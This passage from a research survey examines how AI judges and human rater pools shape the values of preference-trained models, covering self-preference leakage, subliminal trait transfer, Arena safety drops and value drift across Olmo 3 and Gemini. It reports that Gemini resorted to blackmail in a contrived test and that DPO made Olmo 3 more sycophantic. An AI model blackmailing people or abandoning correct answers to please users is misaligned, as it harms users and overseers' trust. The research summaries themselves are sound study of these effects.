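| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had evidently picked up distinctive habits. When the researchers used another model to remove distinctive style from the answers, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had a similar effect. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and larger on tasks like writing.

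Li and colleagues studied leakage in evaluation, where it inflates a student model's score. The same bias could affect a preference dataset whenever a model related to the judge wrote one of the responses. Warning the judge about the bias did not help. Correcting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced one measure of the bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

### Whose views the labels match

If an AI judge's labels reflect one social group's tastes, they will spread those tastes at scale. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in about 75,000 labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models rated online comments for toxicity or offensiveness and emails for politeness, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people whose gender, race and education they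 knew.

The models did not consistently agree more with any one group of raters. They agreed more often with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, for example, but less often on one of the toxicity datasets. The largest differences between groups were only about five percentage points. How much the human raters disagreed with each other predicted whether a model would agree with any one of them far better than the rater's group did.

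Brown and colleagues conclude that underrepresentation of particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. That conclusion is reasonable for the groups and tasks they studied, but they treated all non-White raters as one group and did not examine political views, religion or nationality. The models also rated single texts, whereas preference labels compare two responses, which may take opposite sides on abortion or immigration.

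AI judges may also resemble one kind of rater more than another for reasons unrelated to demographics. Jha found, for example, that they agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts.

### Whether principles govern the labels

Written principles are supposed to make labels easier to understand. Bai and colleagues point out that anyone can read a page of principles, while tens of thousands of human labels are too many to read and summarise to find out what they will teach a model. Reading the principles helps only if they determine the labels.

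Buyl and colleagues tested how often a set of principles fails to determine which of two responses is better. They asked GPT-4o which response in each pair better fitted each of 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, using pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. On the rest, either every principle that favoured a response favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

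When the principles agreed on which response was better, HH-RLHF's human raters had chosen the other one 28.9% of the time. The researchers then asked AI models only which response was better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the agreed choice 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time, but its answers were compared with its own reading of the principles. A small Llama model went against the agreed choice 66.1% of the time, so an AI model's judgments do not automatically reflect the values in a constitution.

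When principles conflicted, the human raters tended to favor rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. The three commercial models mostly prioritized democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views. GPT-4o ranked 35.1% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human raters. DeepSeek-V3 did so for 52.8% of pairs, about what a random ranking would give.

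These judges had not seen the principles, so the results show which leanings influence a judge's labels when its instructions are incomplete. Two experiments from the section on auditing show how far instructions can override those leanings. GPT-4o's choices changed a great deal when Findeis and colleagues gave it written rules and when Zhang and colleagues told it to favour one value. But even with the rules, GPT-4o disagreed with a third of the human labels that Findeis and colleagues had reversed, so instructions do not give a developer full control.

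In Constitutional AI, the judge model labels each comparison using one principle chosen at random, so conflicts between principles are settled by how many fall on each side. Suppose that 12 of the 16 principles favour candid answers to a certain kind of question and four favour cautious ones. If the judge follows each principle perfectly, about 75% of the labels for such questions will favour candour. Adding four more principles that favour caution would reduce this to about 60%, even if they only reworded the four cautious ones. Bai and colleagues describe many of their 16 principles as quite similar, so the ideas repeated across principles had extra weight in the labels.

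Principles are easy to revise. When Anthropic's researchers trained an assistant for too long, it became harsh towards users or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and overreactive answers, and the assistant's behaviour seemed to improve, though they judged this by reading examples and did not measure the change.

### How a judge's values reach the trained model

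A judge, like a human rater, can pass on a preference through its labels only if the responses differ in the relevant way. It has more influence if it also writes the responses. A label records only which of two answers won, whereas SFT teaches the student to imitate every token of an answer, and UltraFeedback answers average 305 tokens. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found a leakage score of 23.6% when students imitated answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, but 5.2% when those models only labelled pairs for DPO. The two training methods differ in other ways, and the score measures how much a judge favours a student, not whether they share values. Still, a developer who wants to limit a judge's influence has reason to check the source of the responses as well as the labels.

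#### Subliminal learning

Some traits can pass between models through text that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal.

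Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally passed from teacher to student only when both had the same base model, meaning the same network before fine-tuning. Their explanation is that the teacher's trait slightly changes all its outputs, including the numbers. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to reproduce those outputs tends to change its own weights in the same direction, which would not be expected of a student that starts from different weights.

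It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. If that is right, developers who update all of a model's weights have less reason to worry. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to transfer together, especially early in training, so a student may also acquire traits related to the teacher's.

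Preference labels can carry such traits too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), biased judges passed traits to neutral students even though each label recorded only which of two responses won. The main experiments assumed that the judge had access to the responses' probabilities, and the paper leaves tests across different model architectures to future work.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's trait passed to the student through the scores the judge gave its answers during reinforcement learning. The judge was the student's own base model with an added instruction such as "You love elephants." Reinforcement learning also changes a student in many ways unrelated to elephants, so the researchers ran each experiment twice from the same starting weights and prompts, using a judge told to love a different animal in the second run. They measured how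 far each student shifted towards one animal's name over the other's, then subtracted one shift from the other to remove the changes both runs shared and isolate the effect of the judge's trait.

Cloud and colleagues found that this kind of transfer depends on the two models sharing a base, so GPT-4 should not pass traits to a Llama model in this way when it labels UltraFeedback. The risk is greater when a company uses one of its own models to judge another built on the same base. Anthropic came close to doing this in Constitutional AI, where the judge and the assistant came from the same series of models. Removing suspicious text from the data would not help, because the responses need not mention the trait. Using a judge with a different base model should prevent this transfer, but the judge's ordinary preferences would still affect the labels.

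## Models trained on one source at a time

Most of the experiments described so far examined a single source, each with its own model and tests. Ivison and colleagues compared many sources using the same procedure. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model with SFT but no preference training, and trained separate copies with DPO on 13 datasets. There were 14 runs because they used UltraFeedback twice, with two ways of turning GPT-4's scores into labels. They tested every copy on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The table shows ten of the runs, and its last column averages the six categories.

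| Who judged | Dataset | Pairs | Safety | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting model) | – | – | 91.8 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Forum voters | SHP-2 | 500,000 | 90.4 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Forum voters | Stack Exchange | 500,000 | 92.6 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot users | Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 67.3 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot users | Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
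| Paid workers | HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 93.1 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| Paid workers | HelpSteer | 9,270 | 92.5 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Paid workers | AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 90.7 | 56.1 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| AI model | AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 19,465 | 89.5 | 57.7 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AI model | Nectar | 180,099 | 93.1 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| AI model | UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 91.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

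The other four runs averaged between 56.9 and 60.3. They used two small AI-made datasets, a set of correct and incorrect maths solutions, and the second version of UltraFeedback. Unlike HelpSteer3, none of the datasets relied on specialists, so the table has no row for experts.

No copy's score for factual knowledge changed by more than a point. Coding scores sometimes fell. Even training on Stack Exchange, whose best-known site is about programming, lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 39.6. The big changes were in truthfulness, instruction following and, for the Arena data, safety.

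### Safety after training on Arena votes

The safety score combines two tests. ToxiGen uses prompts meant to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier counts the toxic replies. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe requests with 250 harmless ones that look similar, and a model does well by refusing only the unsafe ones. Twelve of the 14 copies scored between 89.5 and 93.1 on safety, while the two Arena copies scored 67.3 and 58.1.

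That fall accounts for Arena's poor averages. If the 2023 copy had kept the starting model's safety score, its average would have been 58.8, ahead of HH-RLHF. Ivison and colleagues infer that Arena's voters generally prefer more toxic answers. The relabelling experiment by Movva and colleagues supports this inference, because changing only the labels repaired much of the damage to a reward model.

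The training method also matters. Using the same 2023 Arena pairs, Ivison and colleagues got a safety score of 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO, which rewards answers the model writes during training. They do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that DPO raises the probability of compliant answers other models wrote, while a model that nearly always refuses rarely writes one for PPO to reward. Their DPO runs also used a smaller β (0.01, compared with 0.05 for PPO), which lets a model move further from its starting point.

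Across the five datasets used with both methods, PPO averaged 2.3 points higher on safety, but this advantage came entirely from Arena. On the other four, PPO averaged 0.2 points lower, so it is not safer in general. Even on Arena, PPO's score of 79.4 was 12 points below the starting model's.

### What else differs between the datasets

The sources in the table differ in their prompts, responses, size and scoring as well as their raters, and other results in the same paper show how much these differences can matter. The table's order, with GPT-4 at the top and Arena's voters at the bottom, may therefore not reflect the raters alone.

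To compare DPO with PPO, Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs and ran DPO again. The model trained on Stack Exchange had scored 67.4 on truthfulness with 500,000 pairs, but it scored 56.2 with the smaller set, slightly below the starting model. The score for HH-RLHF fell from 65.6 to 60.0, while the score for Nectar barely changed. The voters and voting rules were the same in both Stack Exchange runs, so the apparent benefit of forum votes for truthfulness depended on having a lot of them.

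The researchers also trained models on parts of UltraFeedback with prompts from different sources. GPT-4 rated the answers in every part. About 20,000 prompts came from Flan V2, a collection of language tasks written as instructions, and a similar number came from ShareGPT, where people post their ChatGPT conversations. The model trained on Flan prompts scored 91.3 on safety and 48.9 on instruction following, while the one trained on ShareGPT prompts scored 87.5 and 50.3. Training on ShareGPT prompts, like training on Arena votes, lowered safety and improved instruction following, though safety fell far less. Part of the Arena pattern may therefore come from what chatbot users ask, regardless of who judges the answers.

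Results depend even on how one judge's scores are turned into preference labels. Models trained on UltraFeedback averaged 61.0 when the labels came from GPT-4's scores on separate aspects and 60.3 when they came from its single overall score.

The benchmarks also favour some raters. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also grades AlpacaEval, which supplies two of the three instruction-following tests. When Ivison and colleagues weakened the KL penalty in their PPO runs, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose while maths scores fell. They attribute this to the match between the labels and the judge. UltraFeedback still leads when the instruction-following tests are excluded, averaging 62.7 against 61.5 for Nectar and 60.6 for HH-RLHF, so the match does not account for all of its lead.

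### Human and GPT-4 labels in AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the closest match in the table, because one project collected both the human and the AI labels. The team had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write two answers to each of about 10,000 instructions. They gave 34 MTurk workers a 25-question test, kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time, and paid them to pick the better answers. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three workers 65% of the time, almost as often as another worker did (66%).

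In the runs by Ivison and colleagues, models trained on human labels averaged 56.2 and models trained on GPT-4 labels averaged 56.9. Training on the human-labelled copy of the data gave a safety score 1.2 points higher, while training on the GPT-4 copy gave scores 1.5 to 1.8 points higher on reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following. The 0.7-point gap in averages is about as large as the gap between the two ways of using GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback. If that is all an AI rater adds, most of UltraFeedback's lead must come from its prompts, responses and size. Lee and colleagues also found little difference in their experiment with PaLM 2, where people liked models trained on AI labels about as much as models trained on human labels.

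Yet even these two datasets do not match, because the GPT-4 set has twice as many pairs and so must include many that the workers never saw. Both copies also scored within a point of the starting model. A 13-billion-parameter model may have learned little from the answers of a weak 7-billion-parameter one, in which case a real difference between the raters would barely affect the scores.

The order can also reverse, with human labels ahead of GPT-4 labels. Dubois and colleagues trained a model with PPO and asked crowdworkers to compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The version trained on human labels won 55% of the time, the version trained on GPT-4 labels won 50%, and the model before preference training won 44%. The crowdworkers came from the same small group that had supplied the human labels, which may have favored the model trained on those labels. Similarly, GPT-4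 grades some of the benchmarks used by Ivison and colleagues, which may favor models trained on GPT-4 labels.

Dubois and colleagues also found that GPT-4 labeled far more consistently than the workers. A single GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for a human label. As models were optimized further against a reward model trained on human labels, people's approval of their answers rose and then fell. With GPT-4's labels, a GPT-4 judge's approval kept rising. The researchers reproduced the fall with AI labels by mixing 13 simulated annotators and flipping a quarter of their choices at random. A model trained on those noisy labels won only 43% of its human-judged comparisons, compared with 50% for the one trained on GPT-4's consistent labels. Two rater pools with identical tastes could therefore produce different models if one pool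 were more careless.

### Newer comparisons

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compared five preference datasets on eight starting models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, keeping all training settings the same. TuluDPO, the preference data from the Tülu 3 project, beat the other four on every model. It raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama's average score on 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0. UltraFeedback raised it to 51.4, and the human-labelled HelpSteer to 50.4.

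HelpSteer's weak result provides little evidence about human raters. A language model rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse, and a reward model gave its chosen and rejected responses similar scores, so its annotators were often choosing between responses of nearly equal quality. The five datasets are also not all separate sources, because TuluDPO contains a good deal of UltraFeedback.

The same reward model's rankings differed from the labels on 20–30% of the pairs in each of the four general datasets. Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture, UltraMix, from pairs where the rankings matched the labels, and filtered it further by prompt quality and task type. All eight models performed better when trained on UltraMix than on TuluDPO, although UltraMix is 30% smaller. The filtering changed the prompts and responses as well as how they were rated, so even this improvement can't be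 attributed to the change of rater alone.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the responses while keeping the starting model and prompts fixed. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. On UltraFeedback's prompts, they first kept the worst response as the rejected one and used progressively better responses as the chosen one. The trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.8% to 36.5%, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 56.1 to 62.2. When they instead kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

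Their mathematical account of DPO helps to explain this. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent of each other, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

π(r | p) ∝ π₀(r | p) · [π⁺(r | p) / π⁻(r | p)]^(1/β)

Here π⁺ is the probability of response r among the chosen responses, and π⁻ is its probability among the rejected ones. The formula holds whether or not the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. DPO makes a response more likely if it is more common among the chosen responses than the rejected ones, whatever the reason. When one model writes both responses, only the raters' decisions can make π⁺ and π⁻ differ. When the chosen response comes from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, as in part of Olmo 3's data, the fraction reflects the differences between those models, and no rater is needed.

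Pan and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that kept the chosen responses fixed while the model in training generated new rejected ones. It scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as ordinary SFT on the chosen responses (35.8%). In that setting, whoever writes the chosen responses has most of the influence on the trained model.

These findings appear to conflict with those of Ivison and colleagues, who trained separately on UltraFeedback responses from strong, middling and weak models and got average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. They concluded that the choice of winner matters more than the quality of the responses. But the two experiments changed different things. Ivison and colleagues paired responses from models of similar strength, and two strong models may write answers so nearly equal that a label between them carries little information. Much of the gain Pan and colleagues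 found was on AlpacaEval 2, while scores on a maths test rose by only about a point. Pan and colleagues also used the same reward model to rank all their responses, so their experiment cannot show whether a different rater would have produced a different model.

### What the benchmarks can say about values

None of these comparisons measured a model's views on immigration, religion or other subjects on which people's values differ. The safety scores come closest, and they support the claim that DPO on Arena votes made one model much worse at avoiding toxic text and refusing unsafe requests, although the combined score does not show which changed more.

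They are less useful for detecting improvement. The starting model already scored 91.8, and XSTest penalizes refusals of harmless requests, so a very cautious model would not score high. The 1.3-point gain from HH-RLHF is therefore poor evidence that crowdworkers' preferences make a model more careful about harm.

A model's truthfulness score can rise for reasons other than raters valuing honesty. In the experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, a dataset made up entirely of programming problems raised the Llama model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.2, even though raters who compare computer programs express no opinion about popular misconceptions. The gain was almost as large as the one from TuluDPO. The same programming dataset raised the score of a similar-sized Qwen model by only half a point.

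The averages mostly measure ability. UltraFeedback's first place in 2024 was good evidence that it made Tülu 2 a more capable assistant, but no evidence that GPT-4's labels gave the model better or even different values than crowdworkers' labels would have.

### An experiment that would isolate the rater

A clean test would have each rater pool label the same pairs of responses to the same prompts. Some prompts should concern contested questions, with equally well-written responses that take different sides. Each pool would supply the same number of labels on the same scale. Researchers would then train a copy of the same model on each pool's labels, with identical settings. They would test the models before and after training with questions like the 550 that Bhatia and colleagues used. The model that classifies the answers should not be one of the raters.

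The copies would differ somewhat by chance. To measure this, the researchers could split each pool in half and train a copy on each half's labels. They would count a difference between pools as an effect of the rater only if it clearly exceeded the difference between halves. They could also add random errors to the more consistent pool's labels, so that they did not mistake carelessness for a difference in values.

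Existing studies have used parts of this design. Ali and colleagues compared groups of crowdworkers, but they measured toxicity and emotional awareness instead of stances. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* came close to varying only the judge, but the trait it tracked was a favourite animal. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* also used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Some of those preferences appeared in the trained model's answers, but they concern the style of an answer rather than its stance.

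In MultiPref, crowdworkers and experts judged the same 10,461 pairs of responses, so researchers could train one model on each group's judgments and compare the two without collecting new labels. The responses were not written to differ in values, though, so any difference between the models might reflect the groups' style preferences more than their values.

Arena's voters judge answers to questions they asked themselves, and Reddit's voters can see a comment's score before they vote. The full experiment would show whether the two groups' tastes differ by giving them the same prepared pairs, but it would remove the circumstances in which they normally judge. To measure the effect of those circumstances, researchers would also need to compare how the same people rate answers to their own questions and to other people's.

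## How much of the imprint survives the rest of training

The choice of raters might make little difference to the values of a finished chatbot if the earlier stages, pretraining and SFT, have already settled them. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by tracking models' stances through SFT and preference training.

### Stances after SFT

The researchers ran SFT on four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, training each on one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains task instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. At regular intervals, they measured each model's stances with the 550 questions from the first section.

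Developers use WildChat and Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions, but both datasets changed how the smallest Llama model answered questions about immigration. Training on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers by 38 percentage points, and that share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only one point and the supportive share by 15. These shifts matched the most common stance in each dataset. Among examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

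The researchers classified 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals to answer and 38% were balanced discussions. They trace the refusals to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. If a new model learns from WildChat to avoid talking about immigration, anyone comparing its training stages will attribute the habit to SFT, although it may have begun with the preference labels used to train GPT-3.5.

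### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. They concluded that preference training on such datasets causes "minimal to no value drift", but their figures for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut. The table shows the increase in the share of supportive answers, in percentage points.

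| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate action | +20 | +1 | +27 |

The largest change is about 70% as large as the one WildChat caused on immigration. "Minimal" better describes the DPO results, in which no stance on these topics moved by more than 13 points.

The researchers attribute the small changes to a small value gap between the chosen and rejected responses. In most pairs from both datasets, the two responses took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in wording, tone or length. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then made two versions of the dataset, one with the supporting response always marked as chosen and the other with the opposing response always marked as chosen.

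The next table gives the change in the share of answers that took the favoured stance, averaged across all 11 topics and again in percentage points.

| SFT data | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

The WildChat rows are for the smallest Llama model. The Alpaca rows are less certain because the paper prints identical changes for a Llama and a Qwen model, so at least one set must be wrong.

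After SFT on WildChat, DPO changed the model's stances far more than the other methods did. The researchers say DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance it seldom took after SFT. The 46-point rise in opposition to immigration fits that claim, but the 90-point rise in opposition to abortion does not.

PPO barely changed the WildChat model, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. But after Alpaca, PPO moved answers towards opposition even more than DPO did, so the penalty does not always preserve what the model learned in SFT. Another possible reason for the small change in the WildChat model, as with the Arena data, is that PPO rewards only answers the model itself generates, and a model that has learned to stay neutral may rarely generate an opposing one. The researchers also used a learning rate 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO, which could account for some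 of the difference between the methods.

Factors other than a gap in stance can also change a model's stances. On climate action, PPO with UltraFeedback raised support by 20 points, while PPO with pairs written to favour support raised it by only 5 in the WildChat model. The two figures may come from different starting models, but refusals could also explain the difference. If UltraFeedback's labels favour full answers over refusals, a model that used to avoid the subject will start discussing it, and many of its new answers will count as support. The neutral share fell by 18 points, which is consistent with this explanation.

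Paired responses in ordinary datasets also differ in values more than the dataset averages suggest. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched six such datasets, including UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, for pairs in which one response clearly followed a particular value better than the other. They started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and found enough pairs to build sets of 4,000 for 49 of them. DPO on each set consistently moved models towards its value. When a developer trains on a whole dataset, such pairs make up a small part of it, and other pairs may move the model the opposite way.

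### Overwriting an earlier leaning

Preference training often has to change a leaning the model learned in SFT. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied this with survey questions that most Democrats in the United States answer differently from most Republicans. They used SFT to make 11 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ranging from one that always sided with Republicans to one that sided with Democrats 99% of the time. They then trained each copy again on new mixtures of the two parties' answers.

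A second round of SFT largely erased the effect of the first. Each copy became balanced when Democratic answers made up 40% to 60% of the new data, whatever its earlier leaning. DPO on a balanced mixture left each copy close to where it had started, and an extreme copy needed a clear majority of answers from the other party to become balanced. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning with GRPO, no mixture balanced certain copies.

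These results support the view that SFT shapes a model's leanings more than DPO does, and that the difference is not due only to the content of the data. But the models were tested on multiple-choice questions reworded from their training questions, which is very different from giving advice in a conversation. The researchers also found that smaller models picked up these leanings when they learned from the trained models, even when the data they learned from contained no explicit opinion questions.

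### What reward models inherit

With PPO, earlier training also influences the result through the reward model, which itself starts out as a language model. Christian and colleagues followed up the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" with a controlled experiment. They built reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, using identical preference data and settings, and had them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. They then compared the ranks of words about agency (individual goals and achievement) with those of words about communion (relationships with others).

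The Llama-based model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based model did, and communion words lower. This gap was widest at the start of training on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's rose for words such as "families". The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

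With a second dataset, training on more preference pairs made the final gap smaller, and the researchers estimate that overcoming this difference between Gemma and Llama takes about 100,000 pairs or more. That number does not hold in general, since a reward model built from Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models that other researchers had built from Gemma and Llama still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

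These leanings probably last because few preference pairs involve a choice between freedom and love. As with religion in the earlier example, the reward model then relies on what it learned before preference training. The experiment has limits. It used mostly one-word answers, and the researchers trained with LoRA, which may have left more of the base model intact. They also did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so they could not measure how much of the gap would reach its users.

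### Gemini with SFT alone

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind tested how important SFT is in commercial models. They took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, trained them further on only Gemini's SFT data, and compared them with the released models. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task that offered a chance to cheat. They also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

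The SFT-only models scored much like the released ones. The researchers concluded that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-related properties, and that later stages such as reinforcement learning contribute little. This surprised them, and they caution that it may not apply to other developers' models or future versions of Gemini.

In this comparison, Gemini's later training left these scores roughly unchanged, but later training might still be able to change them. The scores would also have stayed about the same if the rewards in that training favoured the same behaviour as the SFT examples. The models that wrote those examples may also have had preference training.

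Google DeepMind studied this kind of inheritance in a follow-up on three of Gemini's odd traits. Gemini sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and it expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong. The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, with answers from different teacher models. The new model picked up the date confusion and the blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from other companies' models. The distress depended more on the prompts than on which model answered them.

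Deleting the examples that seemed to teach an unwanted trait rarely removed it. For date confusion, the researchers picked out the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. They think the remaining Gemini answers make up for the deleted ones, while replacement answers teach the model to do something else. They call these results preliminary and do not know which features of the remaining answers carry the traits.

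The models here learned from example answers, so the results may not carry over to preference pairs. They still suggest that a developer who finds a bad pattern in a preference dataset should consider correcting the affected pairs before deciding to delete them. Movva and colleagues corrected Arena's votes by swapping the labels on pairs where the refusal had lost.

### Olmo 3 before and after DPO

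Olmo 3 is a useful comparison because its developers released its training data and a copy of the model from each stage. Another team used these copies to rank the 7-billion-parameter model's values throughout training. They gave it 43,960 prompts. Each prompt made the model choose implicitly between two of 265 values, such as "trauma responsiveness" and "luxury". A judge model scored every answer against examples that ranged from strongly opposing each value to strongly favouring it. The team then treated each prompt as a match between two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, much as Arena ranks chatbots.

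The ranking of values changed most during the second of two rounds of SFT and during DPO. Values related to safety rose during SFT, fell during DPO, and ranked low in the finished model. The reinforcement learning that followed DPO changed the ranking least, perhaps because it used only tasks with checkable answers.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found a similar decline in a study for the company Goodfire. They examined Dolci, the collection that supplied Olmo 3's preference pairs, and found many pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. DPO on this data made four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, more likely to comply with harmful requests. It also made them less likely to refuse harmless ones, a change many users would welcome.

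DPO also made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, when a user objected to a correct answer, the model gave it up 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. The rate was 35% after training only on the pairs in which a large Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a tiny one wrote the rejected response. Swapping the labels on those pairs lowered it to 0.6%.

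Swapping the labels had this effect even though the pairs seem to contain nothing sycophantic. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of Olmo's chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. The difference was in the models that wrote the responses. The large Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the tiny one. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of writers, the ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

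The researchers could not trace the sycophancy to a small group of pairs. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce it, and training on about 75,000 pairs picked at random produced the full effect. Bhatia and colleagues' measure of the value gap would miss a signal spread across many pairs like this, because it compares the stances of two responses at a time. The result fits the formula that Pan and colleagues derived for DPO, in which anything more common among chosen responses than rejected ones becomes more likely, however faint it is in a single pair. But the researchers tested only sycophancy, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that a writer's views on immigration spread in the same way.

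### Refusals and other differences in measurement

DPO had large effects on Olmo 3's refusals and sycophancy, but it didn't systematically change the model's attitude to risk. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) described that attitude using prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gains and losses. It found no systematic change from reinforcement learning either, and suggests that SFT may be the main source of the differences between versions of the model. Whether preference training appears to change a model's "values" therefore depends on which values researchers test.

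Results can differ for what sounds like the same trait. Bhalla and colleagues trained a Llama model on Olmo's data, and it already scored high on several sycophancy tests after SFT. DPO changed those scores only slightly. The tests cover more kinds of sycophancy than giving way on a factual question, and the base model was also different.

Refusals explain much of the contrast between Olmo 3 and *Value Drifts*. In the Olmo 3 ranking of 265 values, the answer that best expressed a value was often a refusal, such as declining to copy something out of respect for intellectual property. If a model starts refusing less, many of these values fall together. *Value Drifts* counts a refusal as neutral, so the same change would appear there as a shift away from neutrality, and only on topics the model used to refuse. The team studying Olmo 3 wrote a second test designed to avoid refusals. On that test,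 changes in values still tended to follow the earlier measure of refusal, but less closely, so refusals explain only part of the change.

A preference dataset can have a weak effect on one model and a strong effect on another, because the effect also depends on the answers the model already gives. The same team trained Olmo 3's SFT version on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where the chosen response is usually the safer one, and the model became less safe. Both responses in a pair were often much worse than what the model would have written itself, so learning to prefer the better one still meant imitating a poor answer. In another experiment, the team trained one copy on 16,000 of Olmo's preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The swapped labels changed the model's values more, because they pushed it further in the safe direction that SFT had already taught.

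### Predicting value changes from the data

If researchers understood how these factors combine, they could predict a dataset's effect before training on it. Bhalla and colleagues come closest to doing this for broad patterns. They used a sparse autoencoder to break a Llama model's internal activity into features, such as religious discussion or the standard phrases of a refusal, and grouped features that tend to occur together. They measured how much more often each group appeared in chosen responses than in rejected ones, then trained the model with DPO and checked how its answers had changed.

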